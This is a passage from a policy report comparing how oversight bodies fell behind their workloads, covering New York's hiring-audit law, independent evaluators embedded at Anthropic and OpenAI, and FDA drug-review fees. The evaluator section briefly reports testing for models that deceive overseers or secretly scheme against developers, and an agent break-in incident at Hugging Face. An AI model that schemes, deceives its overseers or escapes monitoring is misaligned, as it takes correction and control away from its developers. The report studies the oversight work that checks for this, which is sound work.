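Mayuga (2025), the department's commissioner at the time, told the City Council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* that the department was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues", and described hiring algorithms as outside its usual field. The administration that passed the law had given the department no new resources to build this expertise.

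That shortage is real, but the department also left available help unused. The city's Office of Technology and Innovation had agreed to give technical advice, but the department did not consult it when deciding on possible violations. DLA Piper notes that the department also did not use its own "Enforcement Workbook", a formal procedure for such reviews. Judging an auditor's methods may take a specialist, but a non-specialist with a checklist can confirm that an audit is less than a year old or that the summary states where the data came from.

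Lack of staff is also a weak excuse for not searching more widely. Searching all 391 employers in the Cornell study once, at 30 minutes each, would take one person about 196 hours, or five weeks. The department could then have written to the 373 without a published audit to ask which tools they used and why they thought the law did not apply. Reading the answers and investigating the doubtful ones would have taken much longer, but the department would at least have learned from the search how much work it was missing.

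### The reply and a new commissioner

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to write clearer instructions for complaints, train staff across its divisions, track each case from start to finish, consult the technology office and monitor whether employers renew their audits every year.

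The department declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without complaints. It also would not commit to investigating all of the auditors' 17 findings, though it might look at some. These refusals matter more than its promises to handle complaints better, which will do little when only two arrive in two years. The statement that there was no evidence of widespread violations is also weak, since the department had hardly looked for any. Critics cannot prove that violations are widespread either, because nobody knows how many employers use covered tools.

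The department has changed since that reply. Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner in early 2026. The law firm WilmerHale says in a warning to clients, *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has increased the department's budget and staff and that it has a new Research and Analytics Division. The firm lists algorithmic decisions among the department's priorities and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. In October Levine set out an AI strategy that stresses enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

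This makes it more likely that somebody will check employers who have posted nothing. But the extra staff have plenty of other work, including cases about hidden fees, subscriptions that are hard to cancel and prices based on personal data. Many consumers notice these practices and complain. If the department keeps assigning staff according to complaints, the hiring law will be a low priority however much the department's budget grows.

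### An empty queue and low coverage

Growth in AI use cannot be the main reason enforcement fell short in New York. The department received about one complaint a year. Even if that number doubled annually, it would reach only 32 a year after five years, which a small team could manage. Employers may well have adopted more hiring tools over the same period, but a perfect forecast of that growth would not have helped the department find the problems it missed in 32 audits that other people had already located for it.

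The low number of complaints also made the shortage hard to see. Mayuga told the Council that the department had not received a significant number of complaints and would continue its "education-first approach". That would suggest to a budget official that the law needs no more staff. Without more staff, the department had a reason to keep waiting for complaints, which kept the number low.

The small number of published audits and complaints may partly reflect success. An employer that stops using a tool in New York has no audit to publish and gives applicants nothing to complain about. *Null Compliance* credits the law with making employers consider whether they need these tools. But an employer that ignores the law looks the same from outside, and the department can tell the difference only by asking employers whether they use a tool.

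The researchers propose to take most of this decision away from employers. The law would cover any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, whatever weight the employer says it gives the result. Employers would also have to file their audits in one place, in a common format, so the department could count the employers that had filed and see whose audits were out of date. Its visible workload would rise sharply, probably beyond what its current staff could handle.

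Connecticut's SB5, which takes effect in October 2027, draws partly on New York's law but requires notices instead of bias audits, according to *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). That leaves regulators with fewer documents to check. Employers will still have to judge whether a tool was a "substantial factor" in a decision, and applicants who receive no notice will have as little basis for a complaint as they do in New York.

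## Independent evaluators of AI companies

Employers in New York choose and pay the firms that audit their hiring software. Companies that build frontier models also choose their outside evaluators, although some of these evaluators refuse payment. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* says the company has used outside evaluators since GPT-4, which came out in 2023. For GPT-5, these evaluators tested how well the model could work alone for long periods, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory work in biology and carry out cyberattacks.

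METR, the nonprofit that measures the length of tasks models can complete, is the best known of these groups. It has about 35 employees (Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). It is no longer short of money. METR staff wrote in the *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that each main line of work could use about $5 million in 2026. By August 2026, METR had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, though donors may pay this over several years. METR accepts no payment for assessing companies, but accepts access to their models and free tokens.

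Apollo Research studies whether models scheme, that is, secretly work against their developers' intentions. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, studies how models behave and builds software for examining the records of AI agents.

### From models to whole companies

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists nine reports on particular models or groups of models in 2025, but only two in 2026 up to 20 November, on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The number fell because METR's staff had moved to other work, not because its capacity had collapsed. They published at least nine reviews and investigations of companies' internal practices in 2026, compared with two in 2025.

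Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. Outside testers used to receive a finished model shortly before its release, too late to catch problems that arose earlier in development, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. The danger also depends on how a company supervises its models, which testers can't learn from the model alone.

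Examining a company can take days or months. METR spent six days on site investigating the Hugging Face break-in, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and one person reading a message a minute would need about eight months to read them all. In addition, 7% of the transcripts METR examined were fake.

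For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four companies gave METR their most capable internal models and private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR then wrote a private report for each company, waited for the companies to approve what it could disclose, and published its findings in May. METR intends to repeat the exercise periodically, whether or not anyone has released a new model.

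In October 2026, METR reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents, and OpenAI has since widened the monitoring's coverage.

### Six people at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started. The company also works with SecureBio and Accenture and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

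Six METR employees use Anthropic's equipment and offices. They can use internal systems almost as freely as the company's risk assessors (春夏冬, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, 2026). Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove some sensitive information (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help rival developers. METR was allowed to disclose the removals and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but still have to take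 METR's word for what it means. METR itself was unsure, because much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic's earlier terms allowed it to veto a whole review, but it removed nothing from *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which came out two weeks before the redacted assessment. The reviewers had worked only from the company's internal risk report. Deeper access gave METR better evidence, but more of it was secret.

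The new access produced a public disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The public learned this on 5 November, 16 weeks after 15 July. At the pace of METR's trend since 2023, the length of tasks that models can complete grows by about 80% in that time.

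### Four assessors at OpenAI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise of employee-like access in September. OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November, naming four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the scope of each assessment.

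| Assessor | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far; later, its monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; one public report |
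| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's researchers; also publishes findings |

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but can't ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

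Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a stricter limit. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. The unredacted report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and it will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

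Critics say these terms fall well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

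The critics are right about the promise, since Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. The restriction on conversations may do more damage than the redactions, because evaluators can tell readers when a company has removed evidence but can't report a problem that nobody was able to mention to them.

### How much these teams can cover

Software flagged 9.2 million transcripts in Anthropic's search of its test records. METR's team of six would need about 15 years to read them all at one minute each. Embedded evaluators therefore have to work from samples or let AI do most of the reading, and they see only a tiny part of what a company's models do each day.

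The share of models these evaluators cover is harder to determine. METR's first assessment at OpenAI concerns a single training run, though the largest of its kind, and Transluce will study "a handful" of models. Calculating the share would require knowing how many training runs and internal models OpenAI has. Apollo's six people will spend 24 person-months on four questions, or about six on each. This is serious research on a few subjects, but it is far from continuous supervision.

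Covering more companies would quickly use up METR's staff. METR has tried out risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. A team of six at each company would take 30 of its roughly 35 employees and leave about five to build tests, measure new models and run the organisation.

Companies may not be able to share one team of evaluators. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) says negotiators discussed a rule against evaluators working inside two companies at once, because each company fears its secrets will reach a rival. Under such a rule, the number of evaluators needed would grow in step with the number of companies. The negotiators also discussed having company staff watch the evaluators work, which would also occupy the companies' own safety staff.

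### Why METR's tasks are wearing out

A model's time horizon, as METR measures it, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. In a simplified version of METR's curve, the chance of success is

h / (h + t),

where h is the model's horizon and t is the length of the task. (METR's own curve can be steeper for some models than for others.)

Suppose the longest tasks in METR's set take 16 hours and there are ten of them. A model with a 64-hour horizon would solve about eight, and a model with a 128-hour horizon about nine. Doubling the horizon would add only about one solved task, a difference that luck or a single faulty task could easily erase.

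METR's current tasks can reliably measure time horizons of up to 16 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 already had a horizon of about 12 hours early in 2026, and at the rate of growth since 2023, models go from 12 to 16 hours in less than two months.

Longer tasks would help, but somebody has to time people on them first. The table assumes that METR adds 20 tasks of each length, has three experts attempt each task and pays them $100 an hour.

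| Length of each task | Paid hours | Cost | Calendar time for one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 960 | $96,000 | 2 days |
| 40 hours | 2,400 | $240,000 | 1 week |
| 160 hours | 9,600 | $960,000 | 4 weeks |
| 750 hours | 45,000 | $4.5 million | almost 19 weeks |

The real cost would be higher, because METR would also have to pay experts who fail. Even so, METR could afford the last row with about 6% of its recent commitments. Time is the bigger difficulty. The first expert would take nineteen weeks to finish, and on the trend since 2023, models' time horizon doubles in that time. If the trend holds, models will reach a horizon of 750 hours about two years after they reach 16 hours.

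Instead of timing people, METR could ask experts to estimate how long the tasks would take, as it already does for some of them. Estimates are much cheaper and faster to get, but they add error to a measure that is already imprecise at its upper end.

As test tasks become less useful, evaluators have to depend more on evidence from inside the companies. METR has more recently proposed assessing how much AI speeds up a developer's research, what can be learned from the developer's internal incidents, and whether its agents could cause serious harm without being caught. Another laboratory can't repeat an assessment based on internal records the way it can repeat a test on a public model, and the company decides which of those records to make public.

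### Can a company choose its own examiner?

Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that the free tokens METR receives are worth money, and that some of its funding came through a programme whose funder has backers invested in Anthropic. METR also lacks the legal authority of a bank supervisor, and Anthropic can end its access at any time.

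The point about tokens seems the weakest, since METR could now buy a great many with its donations. But donations can't buy access to an unreleased model, and an evaluator that loses access can't do most of its work. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially or operationally. Any embedded evaluator falls a little short of that standard, because it needs the company's permission to continue. Goodfire's position is more awkward. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

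METR's disagreement with Anthropic over the early-warning threshold is evidence against the charge that METR only says what the company wants to hear. The evidence is limited because METR agreed that the risk was low, and nothing in its review would have stopped a release. Nobody has yet seen what happens when an embedded evaluator concludes that a company should withdraw its main product.

The evaluators' best reply is that they can't get this access any other way. In the United States and Britain, government testers also depend on the companies' consent. In September, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute. If METR had refused Anthropic's terms, the public would have learned less about the July models.

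In the European Union, the AI Office can appoint independent experts and order a company to give them access. METR already gives the Office technical assistance. An evaluator working under such an order would still need METR's skills, but the company could no longer dismiss the evaluator.

### Accreditation and pooled fees

The most detailed American proposal is the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). Under it, the federal government would oversee a clearinghouse that accredits private auditors against minimum standards, collects fees from AI companies that opt in, and assigns an auditor to each company. The plan is also meant to help new auditing firms enter the market. The federation prefers supervised private auditors to a government examiner partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal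 agencies.

Assigning auditors to companies is the most useful of these measures. An auditor who depends on a company for the next contract has an incentive to be lenient, and pooling fees alone wouldn't remove that incentive if the company could still choose its auditor. Accreditation addresses the separate problem of poor audits by unapproved firms, as in New York.

The weakness is that membership is voluntary, so a company that expects an unfavourable audit can stay out without penalty unless customers, insurers or a law make joining worthwhile. The draft bill by Obernolte and Trahan would close part of this gap by requiring companies to hire a licensed auditor.

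Evaluators have also begun to set standards themselves. Transluce will describe the conditions of its OpenAI pilot using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum for the minimum conditions under which evaluators should work. Reporting conditions this way takes little effort and lets readers compare arrangements, but a company can still offer poor conditions as long as some evaluator accepts them.

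A clearinghouse would also need enough auditors. METR is working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Apollo and Transluce have staff committed to OpenAI into early 2027. If a clearinghouse today excluded anyone with a current or recent tie to the company in question, it would have few experienced teams left to send. The fees could pay to train more evaluators, but new evaluators would need time inside a company before they could judge its evidence as well as METR can.

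## US drug regulation: a budget that follows the workload

The clearinghouse that the Federation of American Scientists proposes would rely on fees from AI companies that choose to join. American drug companies, by contrast, have had to pay the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review their products since 1993. Every year the agency recalculates the total fees, partly from a forecast of its own workload. The FDA had fallen well behind on reviews before the fees began and caught up after they began.

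### The backlog of 1992

A company can't sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA approves it. On 1 October 1992 the agency had 695 overdue submissions, according to the FDA's 1995 performance report to Congress. Only 56 concerned new drugs or biologics (products made from living sources). Most of the rest were requests to change how a company manufactured an existing product. The backlog equaled about half a year of submissions.

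Woodcock and Junod write in *PDUFA Lays the Foundation*, an official FDA history, that drug makers counted on the agency being slow and used the delay to finish their applications. The companies therefore caused some of the long approval times themselves.

The FDA itself had resisted fees since the 1950s, arguing that reviews benefited the public and that companies would pass the cost on to patients. Budget officials wanted fees to replace part of the agency's ordinary funding, and in the 1960s they considered cutting its budget by about a third on that basis.

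The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of October 1992 added user fees to the FDA's ordinary budget. The FDA may collect them only if it keeps spending at least a set, inflation-adjusted amount of its own appropriation on drug review. BIO (2026), the biotechnology industry's trade association, says Congress expected the fees to raise $327 million over five years.

In return, the FDA agreed to act within 12 months on 55% of the new-product applications it received in fiscal year 1994, 70% of those from 1995, and 90% by 1997. The FDA's *PDUFA Performance Goals, FY 1993* also set dates for hiring staff and clearing the backlog. This schedule gave the agency time to recruit before the strictest targets applied.

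### Did the fees make reviews faster?

The staff numbers and approval times in the next table come from *Food and Drug Administration* (2002), a report by the GAO, Congress's audit office. The other two rows come from the FDA's 1995 report.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time posts in drug and biologic review | 1,277 (1992) | 2,346 (2000) |
| Overdue submissions from before the fees | 695 (October 1992) | 0 (July 1995) |
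| New-product applications reviewed within 12 months | 42% (1990–91) | 93% (1994) |
| Median approval time, standard drugs | 27 months (1993) | 14 months (2001) |
| Median approval time, priority drugs | 21 months (1993) | 6 months (2001) |

The FDA did eliminate the backlog. It approved about 62% of the 695 submissions, and companies withdrew about 23%, many of which had been inactive for years. The rest received other decisions, such as refusals. NIST, by contrast, took old software flaws off its schedule without analysing them.

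Hiring was hard even with the money in place. By September 1995 the FDA had recruited 1,023 people for a net gain of only 399, because so many others had left.

The fall in approval times is weaker evidence for the fees. The FDA's figures show the median falling from 29 months for applications submitted in 1987 to 21 months for those from 1991, or about two months a year. At that rate, the median would have reached 17 months in 1993, which is what the FDA reported for the first year of the programme. The median for 1994 was also 17. GAO's figures show a bigger drop, but they count drugs by the year of approval, so the early years include applications that had waited a long time.

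A study in the journal *Health Affairs* went further and concluded that the fees had made no difference to approval times, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *PDUFA "has no impact on approval times"* (2003). The Cato Institute likewise sees little evidence that the FDA's budget determined the speed of review before 1992. Companies were also sending better applications, the agency was introducing project management, and both sides were moving to electronic submissions.

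The jump from 42% to 93% within 12 months is harder to explain without the fees and deadlines, especially as new-product applications rose from 96 in 1993 to 126 in 1995. But the FDA can meet a deadline without approving a drug, by sending the applicant a letter asking for more work. Between 1998 and 2001, the share of standard applications approved in the first round fell from 54% to 37%. Both the FDA and the industry acknowledged that the deadlines were causing extra rounds of review.

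### How the FDA sets the total each year

The early programme's income depended on the number of drug applications even though much of its new work didn't, a weakness that an AI office could easily repeat. From 1998 to 2002, fees brought in $57 million less than the FDA had expected because companies submitted fewer applications. Reviewers still had more to do, because the agency had also promised companies prompt meetings while they were developing a drug. A full meeting could take 125 to 545 staff hours.

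Congress has allowed adjustments for workload since fiscal year 2003. The present method, the capacity planning adjustment, dates from 2021 and relies on detailed records of how staff spend their time, which the drug and biologics centres introduced in 2018 and 2019 (FDA's *Resource Capacity Planning and Modernized Time Reporting* gives the dates). It has four steps:

1. Forecast the volume of work in nine categories, including new applications, requests to change a product, meetings, and drugs in human trials.
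2. Use the time records to convert those volumes into full-time posts, and compare the result with the staff already there or about to arrive.
3. Let managers reduce the number if they couldn't fill the posts that year or don't need extra fees to pay for them.
4. Multiply what remains by the full cost of a post.

FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Rates for Fiscal Year 2025* (2024) reports that the drug centre had the equivalent of 2,055 people for review work and expected to need 2,078, a gap of 23. Managers cut the gap to four after accounting for three overlapping posts already agreed with the industry and weighing other factors. All four posts were for the growing work on rare diseases and, at $380,675 each, cost $1,522,700. The biologics centre had a gap of 15, which managers cut to zero.

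The full calculation for 2025 starts from a base that the law sets:

| Item | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Base | 1,358.8 |
| Inflation, at 4.1167% | 55.9 |
| Recruiting and keeping staff | 4.0 |
| Capacity planning adjustment | 1.5 |
| Extra posts agreed in the last renewal | 14.2 |
| Topping up the reserve | 5.0 |
| Other direct costs agreed in the renewal | 39.4 |
| Total | 1,478.7 |

The reserve has to cover at least 10 weeks of operations. If it exceeds 14 weeks, the FDA must lower the fees. In 2024 the reserve was on course to cover only 9.82 weeks, so the FDA added $5 million.

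Companies then pay a fifth of the total through application fees. The FDA divided $295.7 million by the 68.6 full-fee applications it expected, which gave a fee of $4,310,002. The other four-fifths comes from annual fees of $403,889 on products already approved. The annual fees make the budget much steadier, because the number of paid applications can fall sharply, as it did from about 79 in 2021 to 45 in 2022.

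### How much the workload counts

The capacity adjustment supplied only about 0.1% of the 2025 total, while inflation supplied nearly 4%. Managers have usually cut what the formula asked for:

| Fiscal year | Extra posts in the forecast | Posts funded through the adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | more than 300 | a small fraction |
| 2023, drug centre only | 151 | 27 |
| 2025 | 38 | 4 |
| 2026 | not published | 0 |

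Citeline's *PDUFA Needs More Than 300 Additional FTEs* reports that the full staffing increase in 2021 would have cost $98.7 million and that the FDA doubted it could hire so many people. Citeline's later article, *US FDA User Fee Staffing*, found that the agency had overridden its formula all but once. According to the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Rates for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), the agency expected to pay for any new staff in 2026 from fees it was already due to collect.

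The formula still has some value. Each adjustment for staff becomes part of the next year's base, so the agency can keep paying the people it hires. The forecast gap at the drug centre has shrunk each year, which suggests staffing is now close to what the work requires. The agency has also mostly kept to its deadlines, meeting or exceeding eight of ten review goals in 2025, according to the FDA's performance report.

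But most of the growth in the budget came from inflation and from posts that the FDA and the industry negotiated in advance. Drug work also grows slowly. The number of drugs in commercial trials, one of the faster-growing categories, was due to rise by 9% between 2023 and 2025. If the whole workload doubled and each task took as long as before, the two centres would need about 2,550 more people at a cost of roughly $965 million, and fees would have to rise by about two-thirds. Companies might be able to pay that, but the FDA could hardly hire so many reviewers in about 19 months, the time reported AI incidents have recently taken to double.

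### Deadlines and drug safety

The most serious charge against the programme is that deadlines push reviewers into approving unsafe drugs. In March 2008 the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to cause safety problems later. Carpenter published new figures after the FDA found mistakes in the data. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005 later received the FDA's strongest warning or left the market, compared with 5% of 226 other drugs.

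That is a large difference, but it rests on about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. Reviewers may also take longest over drugs whose risks are hardest to judge, and such drugs could cause more trouble later even without a deadline. The FDA first replied that it couldn't reproduce the numbers, and an official pointed out that the agency approves most drugs at or just before the deadline (Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*). Carpenter and other colleagues published a further study in 2012. *Time Enough for Safety*, by Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, corrected that study's data, added other possible causes and found no robust or statistically significant link between the deadlines and later safety problems. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so the reanalysis was not independent of the agency, though Carpenter had conceded real errors in the earlier data.

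Counts of withdrawn drugs don't settle the matter either. GAO found that 3.10% of new drugs approved in the eight years before the fees were later withdrawn for safety reasons (six of 193), compared with 3.47% of those approved in the eight years after (nine of 259). One fewer withdrawal would have erased the increase. The rate rose more sharply between the first and second halves of the later period, from 1.56% to 5.34%, but those figures represent only two and seven drugs. The FDA also noted that American patients were increasingly the first to take new medicines, so rare side effects were more likely to appear in the United States first.

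On balance, the evidence shows that deadlines affect when the FDA decides, but their effect on safety remains unproven. In an article by the Harvard News Office (2008), Carpenter suggested relying less on deadlines and more on steady growth in the agency's resources.

### What went short

Drug review gained 1,069 posts between 1992 and 2000, but the rest of the FDA lost 1,165, leaving the agency slightly smaller overall. Officials told GAO that other programs shrank because Congress left about $250 million of pay rises unfunded and because the agency spent more than the legal minimum on drug review every year to be sure of meeting it. Falling below that minimum would have stopped the fees and forced layoffs. The activities that shrank included inspections of medical device factories.

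Reviewers also gave up training time to meet the deadlines. Those in the biologics centre averaged about 12 days of training a year, while the FDA recommended 20.

For the first ten years, the fees couldn't be used to monitor the safety of drugs already on sale. Congress changed this in 2002, and the FDA planned to spend $71 million on this monitoring over five years and add 100 staff. Congress also relaxed the spending minimum slightly. Both changes were reasonable responses to the criticism, but they came a decade after the extra reviewers.

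Fee income has kept growing faster than public funding. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget*, congressional funding for the FDA rose by about 2% between 2021 and 2026, well below inflation, while fee income rose by more than 30%.

### Dependence on the industry

Fees paid for 7% of drug review in 1993 and nearly half in 2001. The fee total for 2025 equalled about 83% of what drug review cost the year before. Critics worry that an agency so dependent on companies' fees will favour those companies.

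The usual reply, which a speaker made at a House hearing (U.S. Congress, 2002), is that companies buy a timely decision, not a favourable one. Companies do pay the application fee when they apply, before they know the result. The *Health Affairs* researchers also found no sign that the fees led the FDA to favour larger companies.

That does more to address the suspicion that companies buy approvals than the worry that they shape the FDA's agenda. Congress must renew the programme every five years, and the current law runs until September 2027 (FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*). Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates its goals with the industry, although patient and consumer groups also take part. BIO says that as past deadlines approached, the agency prepared layoff notices for thousands of reviewers. With so many jobs at stake, the FDA is poorly placed to refuse the industry's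 requests for faster service.

### AI-enabled medical devices

Software that reads medical scans or otherwise uses AI in treating patients counts as a medical device, and companies pay for its review through a separate fee programme. The basic income target for all devices rises 14%, from $366.5 million in 2026 to $418.3 million in 2027, according to RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*. The fees rise by 10%. The simplest common review route, called 510(k), is for devices similar enough to one already on sale. Its standard fee will be $28,653.

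The published rates depend on application type and company size, with no separate rate for AI. If an AI product takes longer to review than an ordinary device on the same route, its maker pays no more, so fee income would lag behind the workload, as it did when drug reviewers began holding more meetings.

The larger target shows that Congress and the industry are still willing to pay for device reviews, but it doesn't guarantee that experienced reviewers will stay. An administration can dismiss staff even when fees fund their salaries, as the cuts of early 2025 showed.

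### What does not carry over to AI

The FDA can charge for reviews because companies can't sell a drug without one. When its analysts studied possible fees in 1983, they found that only reviews required before sale met all the conditions for a fee. Inspections were a poor fit because they followed no regular schedule, and a company inspected more often than its competitors could see the fee as a penalty. Much of AI oversight looks more like inspection. An office that investigates incidents or looks for employers who ignore an audit law can't charge for each case without raising the same objection.

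Testing frontier models before release looks more like drug review. One difficulty with funding it through fees is that a company that disliked the fee could stop taking part where testing is voluntary. The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems are a closer match to drug review, since some of those systems need an outside assessment before sale.

Drug applications are also easy to count. Each one concerns a particular product and ends in a recorded decision, whereas it is often unclear whether an updated AI model counts as a new one. The FDA gets years of warning because it knows which drugs are in human trials, while AI testers may hear of a model only weeks before its release.

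Time records like the FDA's would help an AI office even if it charged no fees, because they measure how long the work takes as well as how much arrives. But they cover only past work, so if each new model takes longer to test than the last, a forecast based on last year's hours will be too low.

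## Why capacity fell behind: the cases compared

By the FDA's formula, the agency needed more than 300 extra posts in 2021, but it funded only a small fraction of them, partly because it doubted it could hire so many people. A good forecast is evidently not enough to get an office the staff it needs. The other seven bodies may have misjudged how fast their work would grow, or they may have foreseen the growth but lacked the money, people or permission to prepare.

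| Case | What drives the workload | Growth of the workload | Growth of capacity | Lead time | Form of the shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US testing centre | Models offered for testing, depth of tests, new duties | From two company agreements to five in about two years; many new duties in 2025 | Appropriation flat at $10 million since 2024 | More than a year from budget request to money | Probably thin tests and skipped duties |
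| UK AI Security Institute | Length and difficulty of test tasks | Length of cyber tasks doubling every 4.7 months | Technical staff tripled in two years | Not published | Tests that the best models have outgrown |
| EU AI Office | Legal duties, providers, complaints | Jumps when rules start; complaints may follow use, recently up 60% a year | From 85 to 145 people in 19 months | Two years to reach the planned size | Two or three enforcement staff per provider |
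| AI incident collections | Harmful events and press coverage | 55% more incidents in 2025 | Not published | Not published | Late entries and harms nobody reports |
| US vulnerability database | New software flaws | 25% a year for a decade, then a doubling in seven months | 45% more analysed in 2025 than in any earlier year | 22 months to replace a contract, six to train | A queue of over 27,000, which NIST then took off its schedule |
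| New York's hiring law | Complaints | Two complaints in two years | No new money at first | Not published | Cases nobody opened |
| METR and other evaluators | Companies, depth of access, length of tasks | Task length doubling in a little over four months | About 35 staff at METR, with far more money in 2026 | 19 weeks for one expert to attempt a 750-hour task | Unmeasured models and worn-out tests |
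| FDA drug review | Applications and meetings | New-product applications up 31% from 1993 to 1995 | 84% more posts from 1992 to 2000 | Targets phased in over five years | A queue of 695, cleared by 1995 |

These cases do not all involve fast growth. New York's department fell short with about one complaint a year. AISI faces some of the fastest growth but has no visible queue for the best-known models. Only the FDA and the vulnerability database had a large backlog that outsiders could count, perhaps just because drug applications and software flaws are easy to count.

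### Five explanations

| Explanation | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| Straight-line forecasts | Bodies get what they ask for and still fall short |
| Yearly budgeting that adjusts last year's sum | Budgets hardly change, whatever happens to the workload |
| Low pay and slow hiring | Approved posts stay empty |
| Political choice | Officials refuse or cut requests, or never make them |
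| Laws that fix duties before staff | A shortage on the day the duties begin, even without later growth |

Some of these predictions overlap. For example, yearly budgeting and political choice could each explain a flat budget. One way to tell them apart is to check whether anyone could have changed the amount and decided not to.

### What the American centre asked for and got

The American centre's budget papers allow the best test, because they show what officials asked for in each year since it opened.

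| Fiscal year | Request | Outcome | Later or outside estimates of need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $10 million, from four senators | Up to $10 million | None published |
| 2025 | $47.7 million extra for all of NIST's AI work | No such increase; $10 million for the centre | None published |
| 2026 | No increase for any NIST programme | Up to $10 million, plus about $5 million of a loan | $26 million (limited) or $84 million (equipped) |
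| 2027 | $28 million | Undecided | About $100 million, according to Obernolte |

The first year fits the forecasting explanation. Four senators from both parties asked for $10 million to set up the institute, according to Akin's *“Group of Four” Call on Appropriators to Fund AI Safety Institute* (2024). Congress allowed that much but did not add the money. Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* (June 2024) shows that NIST had to take it out of a research budget that Congress had just cut from $890 million to $857 million. NIST's budget that year also contained more than $302 million for local projects, about 30 times the institute's share.

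NIST saw that it needed much more money and staff for AI in the second year and asked for them, so poor forecasting cannot explain why its capacity fell behind. In its *Fiscal Year 2025 Budget Submission to Congress* (2024), NIST asked to raise AI spending from $35 million to $82.7 million and AI posts from 28 to 72, citing the duties in President Biden's executive order. In March 2025 Congress instead passed a full-year stopgap law, which kept the 2024 funding structure, according to Public Knowledge's *FY26 NIST Funding Coalition Letter House* (2025).

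The Trump administration then dropped the request. Its first full budget for the agency, NIST (2025), has a table for programme increases whose only entry is "No increases requested." The budget dates from June 2025, a month before the administration's AI Action Plan gave the centre a long list of new duties.

The 2027 figures are harder to interpret. A shortfall has two parts:

need − grant = (need − request) + (request − grant).

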